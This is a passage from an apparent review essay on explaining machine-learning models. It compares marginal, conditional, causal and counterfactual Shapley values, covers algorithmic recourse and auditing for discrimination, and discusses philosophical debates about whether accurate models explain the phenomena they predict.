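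They checked this on simulated credit data in which age and sex affected the score only through account status and savings. SHAP and the shuffling test gave both attributes scores close to zero, while LEWIS gave scores close to those calculated from the true equations. This shows that LEWIS can measure indirect influence correctly, but not that SHAP was wrong about the algorithm, which made no direct use of age or sex. Similarly, the experiments by Janzing and colleagues cannot show that a method measuring indirect influence is wrong, because their standard of correctness counted only direct influence.

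If the diagram has no causal path from an attribute to the decision, all three LEWIS scores for that attribute are zero, even if the attribute and the decision are correlated. In the example of the auditor who found that car owners get higher credit scores, a correct diagram would lead to a score of zero for car ownership and a score above zero for income.

### Causal Shapley values

*Causal Shapley Values* (Heskes, Claassen and colleagues, 2020) applies the same idea to Shapley values. With marginal expectations, setting some features doesn't change the distribution of the rest, but Heskes and colleagues let the remaining features respond to the ones already set, as they would in the world. They explicitly drop the distinction Janzing and colleagues make between true features and inputs.

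When a feature is added, the expected prediction can change in two ways. The *direct effect* is the change from giving f the feature's value while the features not yet added keep their distribution. The *indirect effect* is the further change when their distribution changes in response. Marginal Shapley values contain only direct effects.

Suppose the bank from the first section starts to record income but keeps its old model, Ŷ = 0.8B, where B is savings. An applicant's income and savings are both one unit above average. If we add income first, expected savings rise by 0.8 and the expected prediction rises by 0.64, all of it indirectly through savings. Adding savings then brings the prediction to 0.8, a contribution of 0.16. If we add savings first, they contribute 0.8 and income contributes nothing. Averaging the two orders gives income 0.32 and savings 0.48.

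Heskes and colleagues compare several causal structures that would all produce the same correlation between two features. For this applicant, the Shapley value of income would be:

| Reason for the correlation | Marginal | Conditional | Causal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income affects savings | 0 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| Savings affect income | 0 | 0.32 | 0 |
| A hidden variable affects both | 0 | 0.32 | 0 |

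Only the causal values depend on the reason for the correlation. They assign credit to income if a change in income would change the prediction, and none otherwise.

An earlier proposal, *asymmetric* Shapley values, counts only the orders in which causes come before their effects. In the first row, income would get 0.64 and savings 0.16. Heskes and colleagues think this may be preferable when events have a clear order in time, but they point out a weakness, which appears in a model that outputs 1 when exactly one of two independent binary features is 1. The two features normally share the credit equally. If someone declares that the first precedes the second, all the credit moves to the second, even though the first has no effect on the second.

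Their example with real data is a model of bicycle rentals in Washington, D.C. The temperature was about 13 °C on both October 10 and December 3, 2012, and the model predicted 6,117 and 6,241 rentals. Marginal Shapley values explained both predictions almost entirely by temperature. But 13 °C is cold for October and mild for December, and the causal values explained the two days differently, crediting both season and temperature. Heskes and colleagues find this closer to how people explain things, but they leave testing that to future user studies. The example also has no independent standard for judging whether either explanation is correct.

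### Counterfactual Shapley values

Causal Shapley values average the effect of an intervention over the population. Lee and colleagues argue that explaining a particular event also requires taking account of what happened in that case. They start from the *natural total effect* of a set of features, which we can calculate as follows if the whole causal model is known:

1. Find the noise terms that could have produced the case.
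2. Draw another case at random and note its values for the features in the set.
3. Work out what the output would have been in the original case with those values.
4. Subtract this from the actual output, and average over many draws.

The *counterfactual Shapley value* of a feature is the amount by which adding it increases this effect, averaged over all orders of adding the features. For the bank's applicant, the values are again 0.32 for income and 0.48 for savings, because income has the same effect on everyone's savings in that world. The two methods can differ when the size of an effect varies from case to case.

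The definition considers sets of features because testing them one at a time would miss some causes. If rain and a sprinkler both wet the grass, removing only one still leaves it wet. The random draw gives unusual causes more credit. Oxygen is a cause of every forest fire, but nearly every randomly drawn case also has oxygen, so it gets much less credit than a lightning strike.

Lee and colleagues set three requirements for an explanation and prove that their values meet them. First, a feature that could not have affected the outcome, given what was observed, must get zero. Second, a feature must get a nonzero value whenever some other method that meets the first requirement would give it one (they prove this for almost all causal models). Third, a more abnormal cause must get more credit than a less abnormal one with the same effect. They report that no earlier method meets all three. Someone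 who wants to know only which inputs f uses has no reason to accept the third requirement, because how unusual an input is does not depend on f.

They tested the values on two sets of images, using features such as colour and facial expression that are not themselves inputs. The first set contained coloured handwritten digits whose hue was strongly correlated with the digit. Lower digits were also paler, and zeros were completely white. They trained one classifier on the coloured images and a second on grayscale versions, so the second could not use hue. Hue should therefore get no credit for any of the second classifier's predictions. It should get some credit for the first classifier's predictions, except on zeros, because changing the hue of a white digit does nothing.

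Conditional Shapley values were the same for both classifiers. Interventional Shapley values correctly assigned hue no credit for the grayscale classifier's predictions, but assigned it some for the colour classifier's, even on zeros. Counterfactual values matched the expected pattern in every case, but for zeros the method produced a range that included 0 rather than a single value, which is consistent with hue having no effect but doesn't establish it.

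The second test used classifiers that predicted whether a celebrity's mouth was open in a photograph. Smiling often opens the mouth, so a classifier might use the smile as a clue. Lee and colleagues trained one classifier on the ordinary data and another on data reweighted to remove the correlation between smiling and an open mouth. They then explained both classifiers' predictions for a photograph of the actor Ryan Gosling smiling with his mouth closed. They reasoned that smiling can open a mouth but not close it, so the smile should get no credit under the second classifier. The counterfactual values gave this result, while the other two methods gave the smile positive credit under both classifiers.

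Lee and colleagues repeated the comparison on 20 images for each of the four combinations of smile and mouth. The signs of the counterfactual values differed between the classifiers where they expected a difference (p < 0.001), while the other methods generally failed to distinguish the classifiers. The digit test is more convincing because a classifier that receives only grayscale images cannot use hue. With the photographs, nobody knows independently that reweighting made the classifier ignore smiles, so that test partly measures agreement with the researchers' expectations.

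Lee and colleagues say that the values remain difficult to calculate for larger problems, both computationally and statistically. *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* (2026) has since used the natural total effect to divide credit for an outcome among a sequence of actions.

### The missing causal diagram

The main objection is that these methods explain the model together with the world. In the table above, the model and the data are the same in every row, but the causal value for income is 0.32 in one and 0 in the others. An auditor of the bank's software may not want a figure that depends on how people save. A wrong causal diagram will make her explanation wrong even if she understands the software perfectly, and she can't determine from records of income and savings which row is correct.

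Supporters of the view admit that causal graphs are hard to get. Beckers calls complete causal models "notoriously hard to come by". In *Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)*, König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup (2022) say that even the graphs are rarely available, and that it is difficult to test whether a graph omits a hidden confounder.

Heskes and colleagues reply that a rough causal order is often enough. For the bicycle model, they put the long-term trend first, then the season, then the weather. They also had to specify whether correlations between features in the same group came from a common cause or from the features affecting one another. The season clearly affects the weather, not the reverse. Income and savings are harder to order, because income can be saved and savings earn interest.

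Galhotra and colleagues reply that every explanation method makes causal assumptions, often without stating them, such as that features are independent. When LEWIS has no diagram, it assumes no confounding and a monotone algorithm. Its scores then just compare the decisions for people who are alike except in one attribute, and Galhotra and colleagues argue that most existing methods do the same. This is a good reply to someone who uses SHAP to advise applicants, but it is weaker against Janzing and colleagues, whose formula for the effect of an input is correct whatever the causal relations among the true features.

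Leaving out the causes of the inputs doesn't help, though, when an explanation is meant as advice. König and colleagues say that guiding action without causal knowledge is impossible, and Beckers's example of a rejected applicant shows why. Without knowing how a pay rise would affect her savings, nobody can tell her whether she needs to earn 85,000 or 100,000. She could get a figure by assuming that the inputs are independent, but she would have no reason to believe it.

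### Advice to a rejected applicant

Researchers call a person's ability to reverse an unfavourable decision *algorithmic recourse*. *A survey of algorithmic recourse* (2020) says that a rejected applicant needs to know why the bank refused them a loan and how to get one in future. König and colleagues add that advice should help applicants improve rather than game the model, because an applicant can get accepted without becoming a better borrower.

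Their example is a hospital that uses a model to screen visitors for Covid. A visitor with a cough could take cough drops, which might change the prediction but would not change whether she is infected. Vaccination would lower her actual risk. To tell these two actions apart, the graph has to include Y as well as the effects of the inputs on one another, as it did for the gift of savings and the pay rise.

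LEWIS recommends the least demanding set of changes whose sufficiency score, the estimated probability that the changes would reverse a rejection, is above a chosen level. In a test on 1,000 simulated rejected applicants, every recommendation had a true sufficiency above 0.9. But sufficiency is defined by the algorithm's decision, so a recommendation can get an applicant approved without making them any more likely to repay.

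König and colleagues instead look for the least demanding action that makes improvement likely. On four simulated or partly simulated datasets, they compared their method with ordinary counterfactual explanations, which ignore causal relations, and with causal recourse, which includes the relations among inputs but leaves out Y. They assumed that the causal knowledge was correct. In the three datasets where gaming was possible, the two older methods almost never led to improvement. When the model predicted programming skill, for example, they recommended adding activity to a profile on the code-sharing site GitHub, while the new method recommended a degree or work experience.

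People who followed any of the methods' advice were usually accepted by the original model. König and colleagues then tried other models, fitted to the same data and about equally accurate. These were unlikely to accept people who had followed the older methods' advice, but accepted those who had followed the new advice nearly as often as the original model had. This matters because organisations often refit their models, and an applicant may spend months following advice. However, the older methods recommended actions that took less work, such as adding to a GitHub profile rather than earning a degree.

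Advice about improvement can also leave out something a person is entitled to know. König and colleagues describe someone refused entry to an event because the model associates her country of origin with Covid. Advice to get vaccinated might help her get in, but it wouldn't explain why she was refused. To contest the decision, she needs to know that the model would have predicted a lower risk if she had come from another country, even though she can't change where she comes from.

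Advice can also change the data on which a bank later retrains its model. *The Role of Causality in Algorithmic Recourse* (Avasarala, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of applicants who open credit cards they don't need in order to raise their credit scores. If many people do this, the number of cards no longer predicts repayment as it used to, and the retrained model may stop rewarding the advice. Avasarala and colleagues look for a *stable* model, one that the bank would get again if it retrained after everyone had responded.

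They tested this on simulated loan data and on records of 30,000 credit card clients in Taiwan. The more strongly people responded to advice, the worse an ordinary model did compared with a stable one. On the simulated data, repeated retraining failed to converge when responses were strong, although a method that adjusted the model in small steps made steady progress. The experiments assumed the causal graph was known, and the outcome scores for the Taiwanese clients came from a logistic regression. The results therefore show how a bank's model and its applicants might affect each other, but they don't show whether real clients would repay more.

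Advice can fail even if the bank never retrains its model. *Algorithmic Recourse Under Competition* (Jabbari, 2026) considers applicants who compete for a limited number of places. If many of them follow the advice and raise their scores, the score needed for acceptance rises too, and some will be rejected again despite reaching their original target.

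## The view that the question asked decides what must be explained

Watson (2022), in *Conceptual challenges for interpretable machine learning*, imagines a patient called Jack. A medical model has diagnosed Jack with a rare disease although he has no symptoms, and because the treatment is dangerous he wants to know why. He may be asking what in the model led to this diagnosis or, if he trusts the diagnosis, what in his body has made him ill. Suppose his doctor enters a lower heart rate and the model no longer diagnoses the disease. Jack then learns something about the model but perhaps nothing about the disease, because heart rate could be a proxy for a biological process that nobody measured.

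Watson calls these the model level and the system level. In his view, defenders of marginal expectations have been answering questions about the model, while defenders of conditional expectations have been answering questions about the system. He thinks their dispute is "dissolved (rather than resolved)" once each side says which level it means. He takes the idea from the philosopher Luciano Floridi, who holds that a question has no definite answer until we know its context, level of abstraction and purpose. For example, someone who asks whether there is beer in the fridge may want a cold drink, or may be worried that the groceries won't fit.

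Causal questions are also easier to answer about the model than about the patient. Anyone with query access to a fixed model can change one input and rerun the same case, which no clinical trial can do with a patient. Questions about Jack's body involve all the usual difficulties of causal inference, including hidden confounders.

### Staying true to the data

Chen and colleagues argued in 2020 that the choice is between being "true to the model" and being "true to the data". They call marginal expectations "interventional" and conditional ones "observational". The term "interventional" is confusing because other researchers use it for causal Shapley values. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) also uses the phrases "true to the model" and "true to the data", but classifies several earlier papers the opposite way from Chen and colleagues.

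Chen and colleagues compared the marginal and conditional methods on the linear model f = x1 + 2x2 + 3x3, for a case in which every feature is 1 and the average of each is 0. If the features are independent, both methods give x1, x2 and x3 values of 1, 2 and 3. If x2 and x3 have a correlation of 0.8, the marginal values stay the same but the conditional values become 1, 2.4 and 2.6. Knowing x2 now also helps predict x3, so some of the credit for x3 moves to x2. A smaller amount moves the other way.

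They found the same effect in health survey records of 25,535 people. Their linear model predicted death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist size. Body mass index was not an input, so its marginal Shapley value was zero. When they added it to the list of features to explain, its conditional value was nonzero, and the other features received less credit. A conditional explanation therefore depends on which features the analyst lists.

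*Shapley explainability on the data manifold* gives a more exact reason for saying that conditional values describe the data. Suppose a model is as accurate as possible, so that f(x) is the true probability P(y | x). If we know only the features in a set S, the conditional expectation is

E[f(X) | x_S] = P(y | x_S)

The right-hand side no longer contains the model, only how well the known features predict the outcome, so any other model of the same accuracy would get the same explanation. The paper checked this on a survey of drug use, with a random forest that predicted from ten yes-or-no features whether people had taken LSD. The researchers trained a separate forest on each of the 1,024 subsets of features and measured how much accuracy each feature added. The results agreed with the conditional Shapley values of the original forest.

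A test on outliers from the same paper is harder to fit into Watson's scheme. The researchers simulated cases with 20 features that agreed with one another, except in 1% of cases, where the first five disagreed with the rest. A detector found all of these outliers. The researchers counted an explanation as wrong unless those five features got the most credit. Marginal values were wrong for a quarter of the outliers when there was little noise and for two-thirds when there was more, while conditional values were wrong far less often. "Why did the detector flag this case?" sounds like a question about the model, yet marginal values did worse. But the researchers judged correctness by how they had generated the data, so the test favoured conditional values, which follow the data.

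### A lender's model and a search for genes

Chen and colleagues ran two experiments to show that each method does better on the question it is meant to answer. In the first, they fitted a logistic regression to records from the lending site LendingClub to predict which borrowers would default. They used each method to rank each applicant's features by Shapley value, then set up to ten features to their averages, one at a time from the top of the ranking. The predicted risk fell much faster with the marginal ranking.

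This result was nearly inevitable. The experiment measured risk as log odds, and a logistic regression is linear on that scale, so moving a feature to its average lowers the risk by exactly that feature's marginal Shapley value. A conditional ranking can waste a step on a feature that the model hardly uses. The experiment illustrates well what marginal values measure, but it is a weak test of which ranking is better.

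It also assumes that an applicant can change one feature without changing the others. Chen and colleagues say that rejected applicants want to know what they would have to change to get a loan, and conclude that the explanation should be true to the model. Watson (2021), in *Rational Shapley Values*, assigns the same task to the system level. He cites a proof by Karimi and colleagues that advice that ignores causal relations is guaranteed to work only when the features it changes have no effects on others. So supporters of the same view choose different targets for the same rejected applicant. Perhaps Chen and colleagues are asking what the application form would have to contain, while Watson is asking what the applicant should do. If so, "advising an applicant" is too vague a purpose to determine which target to explain.

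The second experiment used gene measurements from patients with acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer. Chen and colleagues picked 40 of 1,000 genes at random and simulated each patient's drug response as the sum of those 40 measurements plus noise, so they knew the true causes. They fitted a Lasso, a linear model that sets many coefficients to zero, and ranked the genes by the average size of their Shapley values, once with marginal values and once with conditional ones. They found more of the 40 genes with either ranking than they would have by chance, and more with the conditional ranking than with the marginal one.

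This happens because a Lasso tends to keep one or two genes from a correlated group and drop the others, which may include the gene that matters. That gene's marginal value is then zero, but its conditional value is not, because it is correlated with a gene the model kept.

Chen and colleagues then replaced the Lasso with an Elastic Net, which tends to share its coefficients among correlated features. Marginal values found more of the true genes for the Elastic Net than for the Lasso, and did about as well as conditional values for the Lasso. Fitting the Elastic Net took seconds, whereas the conditional calculation took six hours on a laptop. A biologist can therefore learn about the data from an explanation that is true to the model, if she chooses the right sort of model. This weakens the idea that each purpose has its own method of explanation.

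### Data and causes

An explanation can be "true to the data" without being "true to the world", a distinction that is easy to miss because the gene experiment counted true causes. Conditional expectations contain only correlations, which is why savings got credit even when the bank's refitted model used only income. In the same way, the method that restores credit to a dropped cause also gives credit to genes that merely vary with a cause. A laboratory choosing which genes to test next can tolerate this because the tests will identify the causes, but stopping before those tests would be a mistake.

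Watson's two papers differ on whether to use conditional measures to learn about causes. *Conceptual challenges for interpretable machine learning* recommends them for finding the causal structure of a system. *Rational Shapley Values* separates three cases. Marginal expectations suit questions about the model, and conditional expectations suit questions about the system when causal relations are unknown or don't apply, as with the pixels of an image. Discovery and planning need causal Shapley values, because the conditional approach "fails to distinguish between correlation and causation". The three-way division is better, but it requires anyone who wants to learn about causes to start with a causal diagram, or at least a rough causal order.

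The term "conditional" is itself ambiguous. One conditional measure that Watson discusses tests whether a feature adds information about the outcome once all the others are known. Savings add no information about repayment once income is known, so they have no importance by this test, but conditional Shapley values still give them credit. Someone who has decided to ask about the system and to respect the correlations in the data can therefore get either answer, depending on the measure.

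### Writing the choice into the explanation

Watson, Gultchin and colleagues (2021), in *Local Explanations via Necessity and Sufficiency*, require the analyst to specify the model, a *context*, a list of candidate factors and an order of preference among them before computing anything. The context is the distribution of cases used for the comparison. A factor is a condition that a case either meets or doesn't, such as having savings above 50,000.

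The *probability of sufficiency* is the share of cases meeting the condition that get the prediction in question. The *probability of necessity* is the share of cases with that prediction that meet the condition. Suppose 100 people in the context have savings above 50,000, and the model approves 90 of them and makes 300 approvals in all. The condition has a sufficiency of 0.9 and a necessity of 0.3. Necessity here differs from the necessity score in LEWIS. The method looks for the most preferred conditions whose sufficiency is above a chosen threshold.

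Watson and colleagues prove that a Shapley value is a feature's average contribution to sufficiency. Marginal, conditional and causal Shapley values then differ only in the context, so the dispute between them is about one setting, which the analyst must choose. Watson and colleagues also object to the claim by Galhotra and colleagues that non-causal uses of necessity and sufficiency are incorrect.

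The context matters a good deal in their example from German credit data. The model turns down a 23-year-old man with a skilled job who wants a 45-month loan. When the context treats the features as independent, the lowest-cost suggestions include getting a highly skilled job, at a cost of 1, and shortening the loan to 30 months, at 1.25. When the context comes from a causal model, the lowest-cost suggestion is turning 24, at 0.07, because age affects other features. The researchers set the sufficiency threshold at zero for this example, so it shows how the context changes the suggestions, but not that turning 24 would get him the loan.

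*Rational Shapley Values* goes further and lets the user's preferences choose the comparison. Watson describes two diabetes patients, Bert and Ernie, with identical measurements. Bert can't imagine life without bread and pasta, so he would rather cut down on fat, which Watson takes to be slightly better for losing weight. Ernie would rather give up carbohydrates than meat, and that has the added benefit of lowering blood pressure. Using a different comparison group for each man, Watson gets these Shapley values from the same model:

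| Patient | Body mass index | Blood pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Bert | 94.9 | 29.2 |
| Ernie | 42.6 | 66.9 |

Both rows can be correct, since each describes how the patient differs from a particular group. But nobody can tell from the numbers alone what the group was. A doctor who saw only Bert's row might conclude that weight matters more than blood pressure in this disease, and she would conclude the opposite from Ernie's.

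### Whether people keep the targets apart

The dispute has continued, which suggests that it is more than a misunderstanding. In February 2026, *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)* (2026) described the marginal version as dominant in recent work, while *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) described the conditional version as standard. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026) calls the choice unsettled and, like Watson, matches each version to a different question.

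Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, argue that the whole field still confuses the model with the world. They say the field's methods explain the model by default, but companies sell them to hospitals and banks, where people naturally take the explanations to be about patients and borrowers. They distinguish two mistakes that can occur together or separately. One is treating a correlation inside the model as a cause of its output, and the other is treating something true of the model as true of the world.

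The most useful example is the *suppressor variable*, an input that is unrelated to the outcome but helps the model correct another input. Suppose a model predicts people's body weight from their clothed weight on a scale and the weight of their clothes. The best model subtracts the second from the first. The weight of the clothes then has a coefficient of −1, so an explanation of the model has to mention it, even if heavier people don't wear heavier clothes. That explanation is true of the model, but a reader who takes it to be about body weight will wrongly conclude that people in heavier clothes tend to weigh less.

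Another of their examples is less clear. In a study of a language model that assigned neuroradiology protocols, an explanation method highlighted words whose removal made the model perform much worse, but experts found that these words often missed the clinically decisive concepts. Afroogh and colleagues count this against the explanations but admit that the model itself might have been relying on the wrong words. If so, the explanation was right about the model, and the experts had found a fault in the model.

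Afroogh and colleagues would keep these tools for developers who study models, and would have experts verify a system's outputs instead of giving users explanations of them. They agree with Watson that the two targets differ but are less hopeful that users will remember the difference, and some evidence supports their doubt. Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, showed 37 participants, including professional fraud analysts, explanations based on eight versions of the Shapley value, all displayed the same way. Over 3,735 case reviews, no version made participants' decisions more accurate than having no explanation did, but explanations made participants more confident.

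The participants had to decide whether a case was risky, for example whether a transaction was fraudulent, which is a question about the world. All eight versions were about the model or the data. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues left out causal versions because they considered them impractical for fast systems. The result is therefore what we would expect on Watson's view when people get an answer to a question they didn't ask. It doesn't show whether the choice of version matters to someone inspecting the model.

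### Checking a model for discrimination

Watson gives this job to the model level. If Jack suspects that the model misdiagnosed him because of his race, he needs to know what the model has learned, and Watson recommends marginal measures. But suppose the law forbids a bank to favour older applicants. Age and savings have a correlation of 0.5, and both have a variance of 1. One bank uses the original model, Ŷ = 0.8B, which ignores age. Another uses Ŷ = 0.6B + 0.2 × age. For an applicant one unit above average in both, the Shapley values are:

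| Model | Method | Savings | Age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores age | Marginal | 0.8 | 0 |
| Ignores age | Conditional | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Uses age | Marginal | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Uses age | Conditional | 0.5 | 0.3 |

The two middle rows are the same, so an auditor who receives the figures 0.6 and 0.2 can't tell whether the bank uses age unless she knows which method produced them. With only marginal values, she will clear the bank that ignores age, even though its older applicants get higher scores on average. With only conditional values, she can't tell explicit use of age from indirect use. The remedies also differ, because deleting the age field would change the scores at only one of the banks.

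*Shapley explainability on the data manifold* shows how a developer could exploit this. The researchers trained a neural network to predict whether people earned more than $50,000, then trained it further with a penalty for depending on sex. The new network made the same predictions for 98.5% of the data. The marginal value for sex was now zero, but the conditional values were much the same for both networks. The paper concludes that marginal values can hide bias. The zero value correctly showed that the network no longer relied on the entry for sex, but it did not show that the predictions had become fairer.

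Watson's own audit raises the same difficulty. COMPAS is software that gives American courts risk scores for defendants. Its makers have not released the code or training data, so Watson trained a random forest to imitate its scores, using records of people arrested in a Florida county. The inputs were age, prior offences, whether the charge was a felony, race and sex. Of the 264 defendants with the highest predicted scores, 94% were African American, compared with 60% of the whole dataset. Race received credit under marginal, conditional and causal values, and more under causal values than marginal ones because Watson's causal order let race affect the criminal record as well as the score.

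Watson still prefers the marginal figure for an audit. But the difference between the two figures is the influence of race that passes through the criminal record, which many people worried about discrimination would want to know about. The marginal figure also can't establish that COMPAS uses race, because it describes a forest to which Watson himself supplied race as an input. Afroogh and colleagues warn against this inference, citing an explanation that made a criminal justice model appear to depend on race when it more likely depended on age.

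Outsiders may have no choice of method. *ExplainerPFN* (2026) presents a tool for people who have a model's predictions but cannot query it. The tool can offer only explanations that are true to the data, even if its users would rather ask a different question.

A defender of Watson's view could answer that "is this model discriminatory?" is several questions. Whether the bank uses age is about the model, whether its scores vary with age is about the data, and whether age affects the scores through savings is about the world. Each has its own kind of answer, so the view still holds. But the purpose no longer determines a single thing to explain, and the auditor has to ask all three questions and compare the answers.

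Sometimes the comparison matters most. Watson describes a model that predicted a low risk of death for pneumonia patients with asthma. It was accurate because doctors knew that asthma made pneumonia more dangerous and sent these patients straight to intensive care, where the extra attention lowered their risk. A hospital that wants to use the model to decide who needs intensive care has to know both that asthma lowers the predicted risk and why asthmatic patients survived. Otherwise, it could not see that acting on the predictions might take away the care that had made them accurate.

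## The view that an accurate model can explain the phenomenon

Scientists often fit a model to learn about its subject, and they tend to trust the most accurate one. Shmueli (2010) warns in *To Explain or to Predict?* that explaining and predicting call for different models. Researchers use an explanatory model to test a theory, so its function has to match the theory's account of the causes. A predictive model can use any function that predicts new cases accurately, whether or not its inputs cause the outcome.

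In one of her examples, researchers studied 461 coin auctions on eBay to find out what determines the final price. The number of bidders probably affects the price, but they left it out because it is itself a result of the bidders' choices. Someone forecasting the price halfway through an auction would include the number of bidders so far, because it improves the forecast. Both choices are sensible, but reading the forecasting model as a list of causes would be a mistake.

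A false model can predict better than the true one. The expected squared error of a prediction is the sum of the noise in the outcome, the squared bias from using the wrong form of model, and the variance from estimating the model on a limited sample. Someone who wants predictions will therefore accept some bias if it reduces the variance by more than the squared bias it adds, even though someone who wants an explanation would try to remove that bias.

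Suppose x1 and x2 both cause Y, and the noise in Y has variance σ². By a result that Shmueli reports, leaving x2 out of a linear model improves its predictions when

σ² > β₂² × S

Here β₂ is the true coefficient of x2, and S is the sum of squares of the part of x2 that x1 doesn't predict. Suppose both inputs have variance 1 and a correlation of 0.9, with β₂ = 0.4 and σ² = 1. In a sample of 20 cases, S is about 20 × (1 − 0.9²) = 3.8. The right-hand side is then about 0.6, so the model without x2 predicts better. With 200 cases it is about 6, and the true model predicts better. More data solves this problem, but it wouldn't help the bank in the loan example, because its records lack income no matter how many borrowers they cover.

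Shmueli still thinks science needs prediction. She treats explanatory power and predictive accuracy as separate scales, so a model can be high on one and low on the other. Ptolemy's astronomy was wrong, but sailors kept navigating by it long after astronomers had given it up. Predictive models can also reveal patterns that no theory has suggested. If a theory predicts much worse than the best predictive model, there is probably something left to discover.

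### Evidence that links a model to the world

Sullivan, in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, argues that when a model predicts well but explains little, the main obstacle is *link uncertainty*, a lack of scientific evidence connecting the model to the phenomenon. Many people instead blame the model's opacity. A neural network, for example, can have millions of adjustable weights, and even its builders can't follow how they combine.

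Her first case is a model that is easy to understand. The economist Thomas Schelling put two kinds of coins on a checkerboard to represent people of two races. Whenever fewer than 30% of a coin's neighbours were of its own kind, he moved it to the nearest free square. The board ended up segregated, even though the rule let a coin stay where up to 70% of its neighbours were of the other kind. This showed how segregation could arise from mild individual preferences, but not how any real city became segregated. Philosophers call this a *how-possibly explanation*. To explain segregation in a real city, researchers needed evidence about why people move, rather than more knowledge of the model, and they collected some of that evidence only years later.

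Sullivan then compares three neural networks that are about equally opaque:

- **Deep Patient** predicts disease from medical records. Its developers trained it on more than 700,000 patients and tested it on 78 diseases, and it raised predictive accuracy by 15%. It did badly on uncomplicated diabetes, which should have been easy. The developers suspected that this was because doctors screen for diabetes at routine check-ups, so having had the test says little about a patient. This suggests that the model relies partly on doctors' decisions to order tests rather than on the causes of disease.
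- **A melanoma classifier** works from photographs of moles. Doctors already have extensive evidence connecting the appearance of a mole with cancer, so Sullivan thinks the classifier can help people understand why a particular mole needs a biopsy.
- **A face classifier** guesses sexual orientation from dating-site photographs. Given five photographs of each person, it could tell a gay man from a straight one 91% of the time, and 83% of the time for women. Its developers took this as support for a theory that hormones before birth affect both orientation and facial features. But the classifier also picked up on grooming and on how people pose for dating profiles, neither of which has anything to do with hormones before birth.

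The three networks are equally opaque but differ in how much understanding they provide, so Sullivan concludes that the difference comes from the evidence outside the model. The comparison is good evidence that a model's link to the world matters, but weaker evidence that opacity doesn't, because none of the three networks is transparent. To test whether opacity matters, we would need two models with equally good links to the world, one opaque and one transparent.

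### Whether people must also understand the model

Other philosophers have replied that explaining a phenomenon with a model does require understanding the model. Sullivan compares the hidden parts of a neural network to a routine that computes factorials inside a climate model. Climate scientists don't need to know which method the routine uses. The critics respond that those scientists do know what a factorial is, while nobody has a comparable description of the function that an image classifier computes. Even for black-and-white pictures of 28 by 28 pixels, there are about 10²³⁶ inputs, and researchers have labelled only some tens of thousands.

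Sullivan accepts that people need a rough idea of what a model responds to. She thinks they can get it from indirect checks such as *saliency maps*, which highlight the parts of an image that most affect the output. Such a map can show, for instance, that a classifier tells wolves from dogs by the snow in the background. The critics answer that each map covers only one image and small changes to it, so a sensible-looking map doesn't guarantee that the classifier works sensibly in general.

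Their main objection is that a model can make accurate predictions for the wrong reasons. The pneumonia model that gave asthmatic patients a low risk of death was accurate, but anyone who used it to explain how asthma affects pneumonia would have wrongly concluded that asthma lowers the risk of death. To rule out such mistakes, researchers have to know what the model relies on, so learning this is part of establishing the link. The critics accept that an opaque model can add to understanding in a weaker sense, by revealing correlations or suggesting what to investigate next.

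In *Link Uncertainty, Implementation, and ML Opacity*, a reply to Michael Tamir and Elay Shech, Sullivan treats the pneumonia case as a failure of the link, because the model had learned the risk under existing treatment. She also says that the features a model relies on can matter for reducing link uncertainty, and that how much people need to know about a model depends on what they want to understand. This leaves a narrower disagreement about how much of the model people have to understand in a given case.

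On that narrower question, the critics have a good point about the melanoma classifier. Medical knowledge links the appearance of moles to cancer, but it doesn't show that the classifier uses the same aspects of their appearance. If doctors had placed rulers beside suspicious moles more often than beside others when photographing them, a classifier could do well by detecting rulers. It would then explain nothing about cancer, even though the medical evidence about moles would be unchanged.

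Sullivan claims that most machine learning models provide only how-possibly explanations until further research supports the link between the model and the phenomenon. Even this may be too generous. Her critics point out that Deep Patient shows how it is possible to *predict* schizophrenia from medical records, not how a person could come to have it.

Sullivan, in *Do ML models represent their targets?*, defends the comparison with Schelling's kind of model by arguing that machine learning models in science work as highly idealised toy models. Jensen (2026), in *Uncertainties about Link Uncertainty*, argues instead that they are *phenomenological models*, which capture regularities in observations without supplying the mechanism behind them. The difference is clear in Sullivan's own cases. Schelling started with a mechanism and no data, so it was uncertain whether his model applied to any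 real city, whereas Deep Patient's developers started with data from real patients and no mechanism. Termine, Ratti and Facchini (2025), in *Machine Learning and Theory-Ladenness*, also compare machine learning models to phenomenological ones, and add that people can build them with little regard to the field's theory.

Jensen therefore replaces link uncertainty with *mechanism uncertainty*, where the model has captured a dependency but nobody knows which causal mechanisms produce it. In the bank's case, savings do predict repayment, but the bank doesn't know that income causes both. An experiment that changed people's savings would help the bank find this out, but more evidence that the model predicts repayment would not.

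### Whether good prediction requires a causal model

This uncertainty may shrink as models improve, because a model that predicts extremely well may have to learn the causal structure of its subject. *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* (Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt, 2024) proves a result of this kind.

They consider an agent that observes some variables, makes a decision and receives a payoff. Making a prediction is one kind of decision, with accuracy as the payoff. The agent's *regret* is the amount by which its average payoff falls short of the best it could have achieved with the same information. The theorem concerns regret under *shifts*, which are interventions that change how variables in the environment get their values. The agent learns which shift has occurred and can adapt its decisions to it. The theorem has three main conditions:

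1. The agent has no regret under any shift in a very large set, which includes interventions on each variable and random mixtures of them.
2. Its decisions affect the payoff directly, without changing anything else in the environment that the payoff depends on.
3. No single decision is best whatever the environment is like.

If these conditions hold, someone who knows how the agent would decide under each shift can, for almost all environments, work out the causal graph and the probabilities for every variable that affects the payoff. If the agent's regret is small but not zero, the resulting causal model is approximate, and its error grows in proportion to the regret.

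The loan example shows why shifts matter. In the original world, income causes both savings and repayment. In a hypothetical second world, savings cause repayment directly, with a coefficient of 0.8, and the noise is adjusted so that the records of savings and repayment look exactly the same as in the original. The best straight line in both worlds is Ŷ = 0.8B, where B is savings, and it is equally accurate in each.

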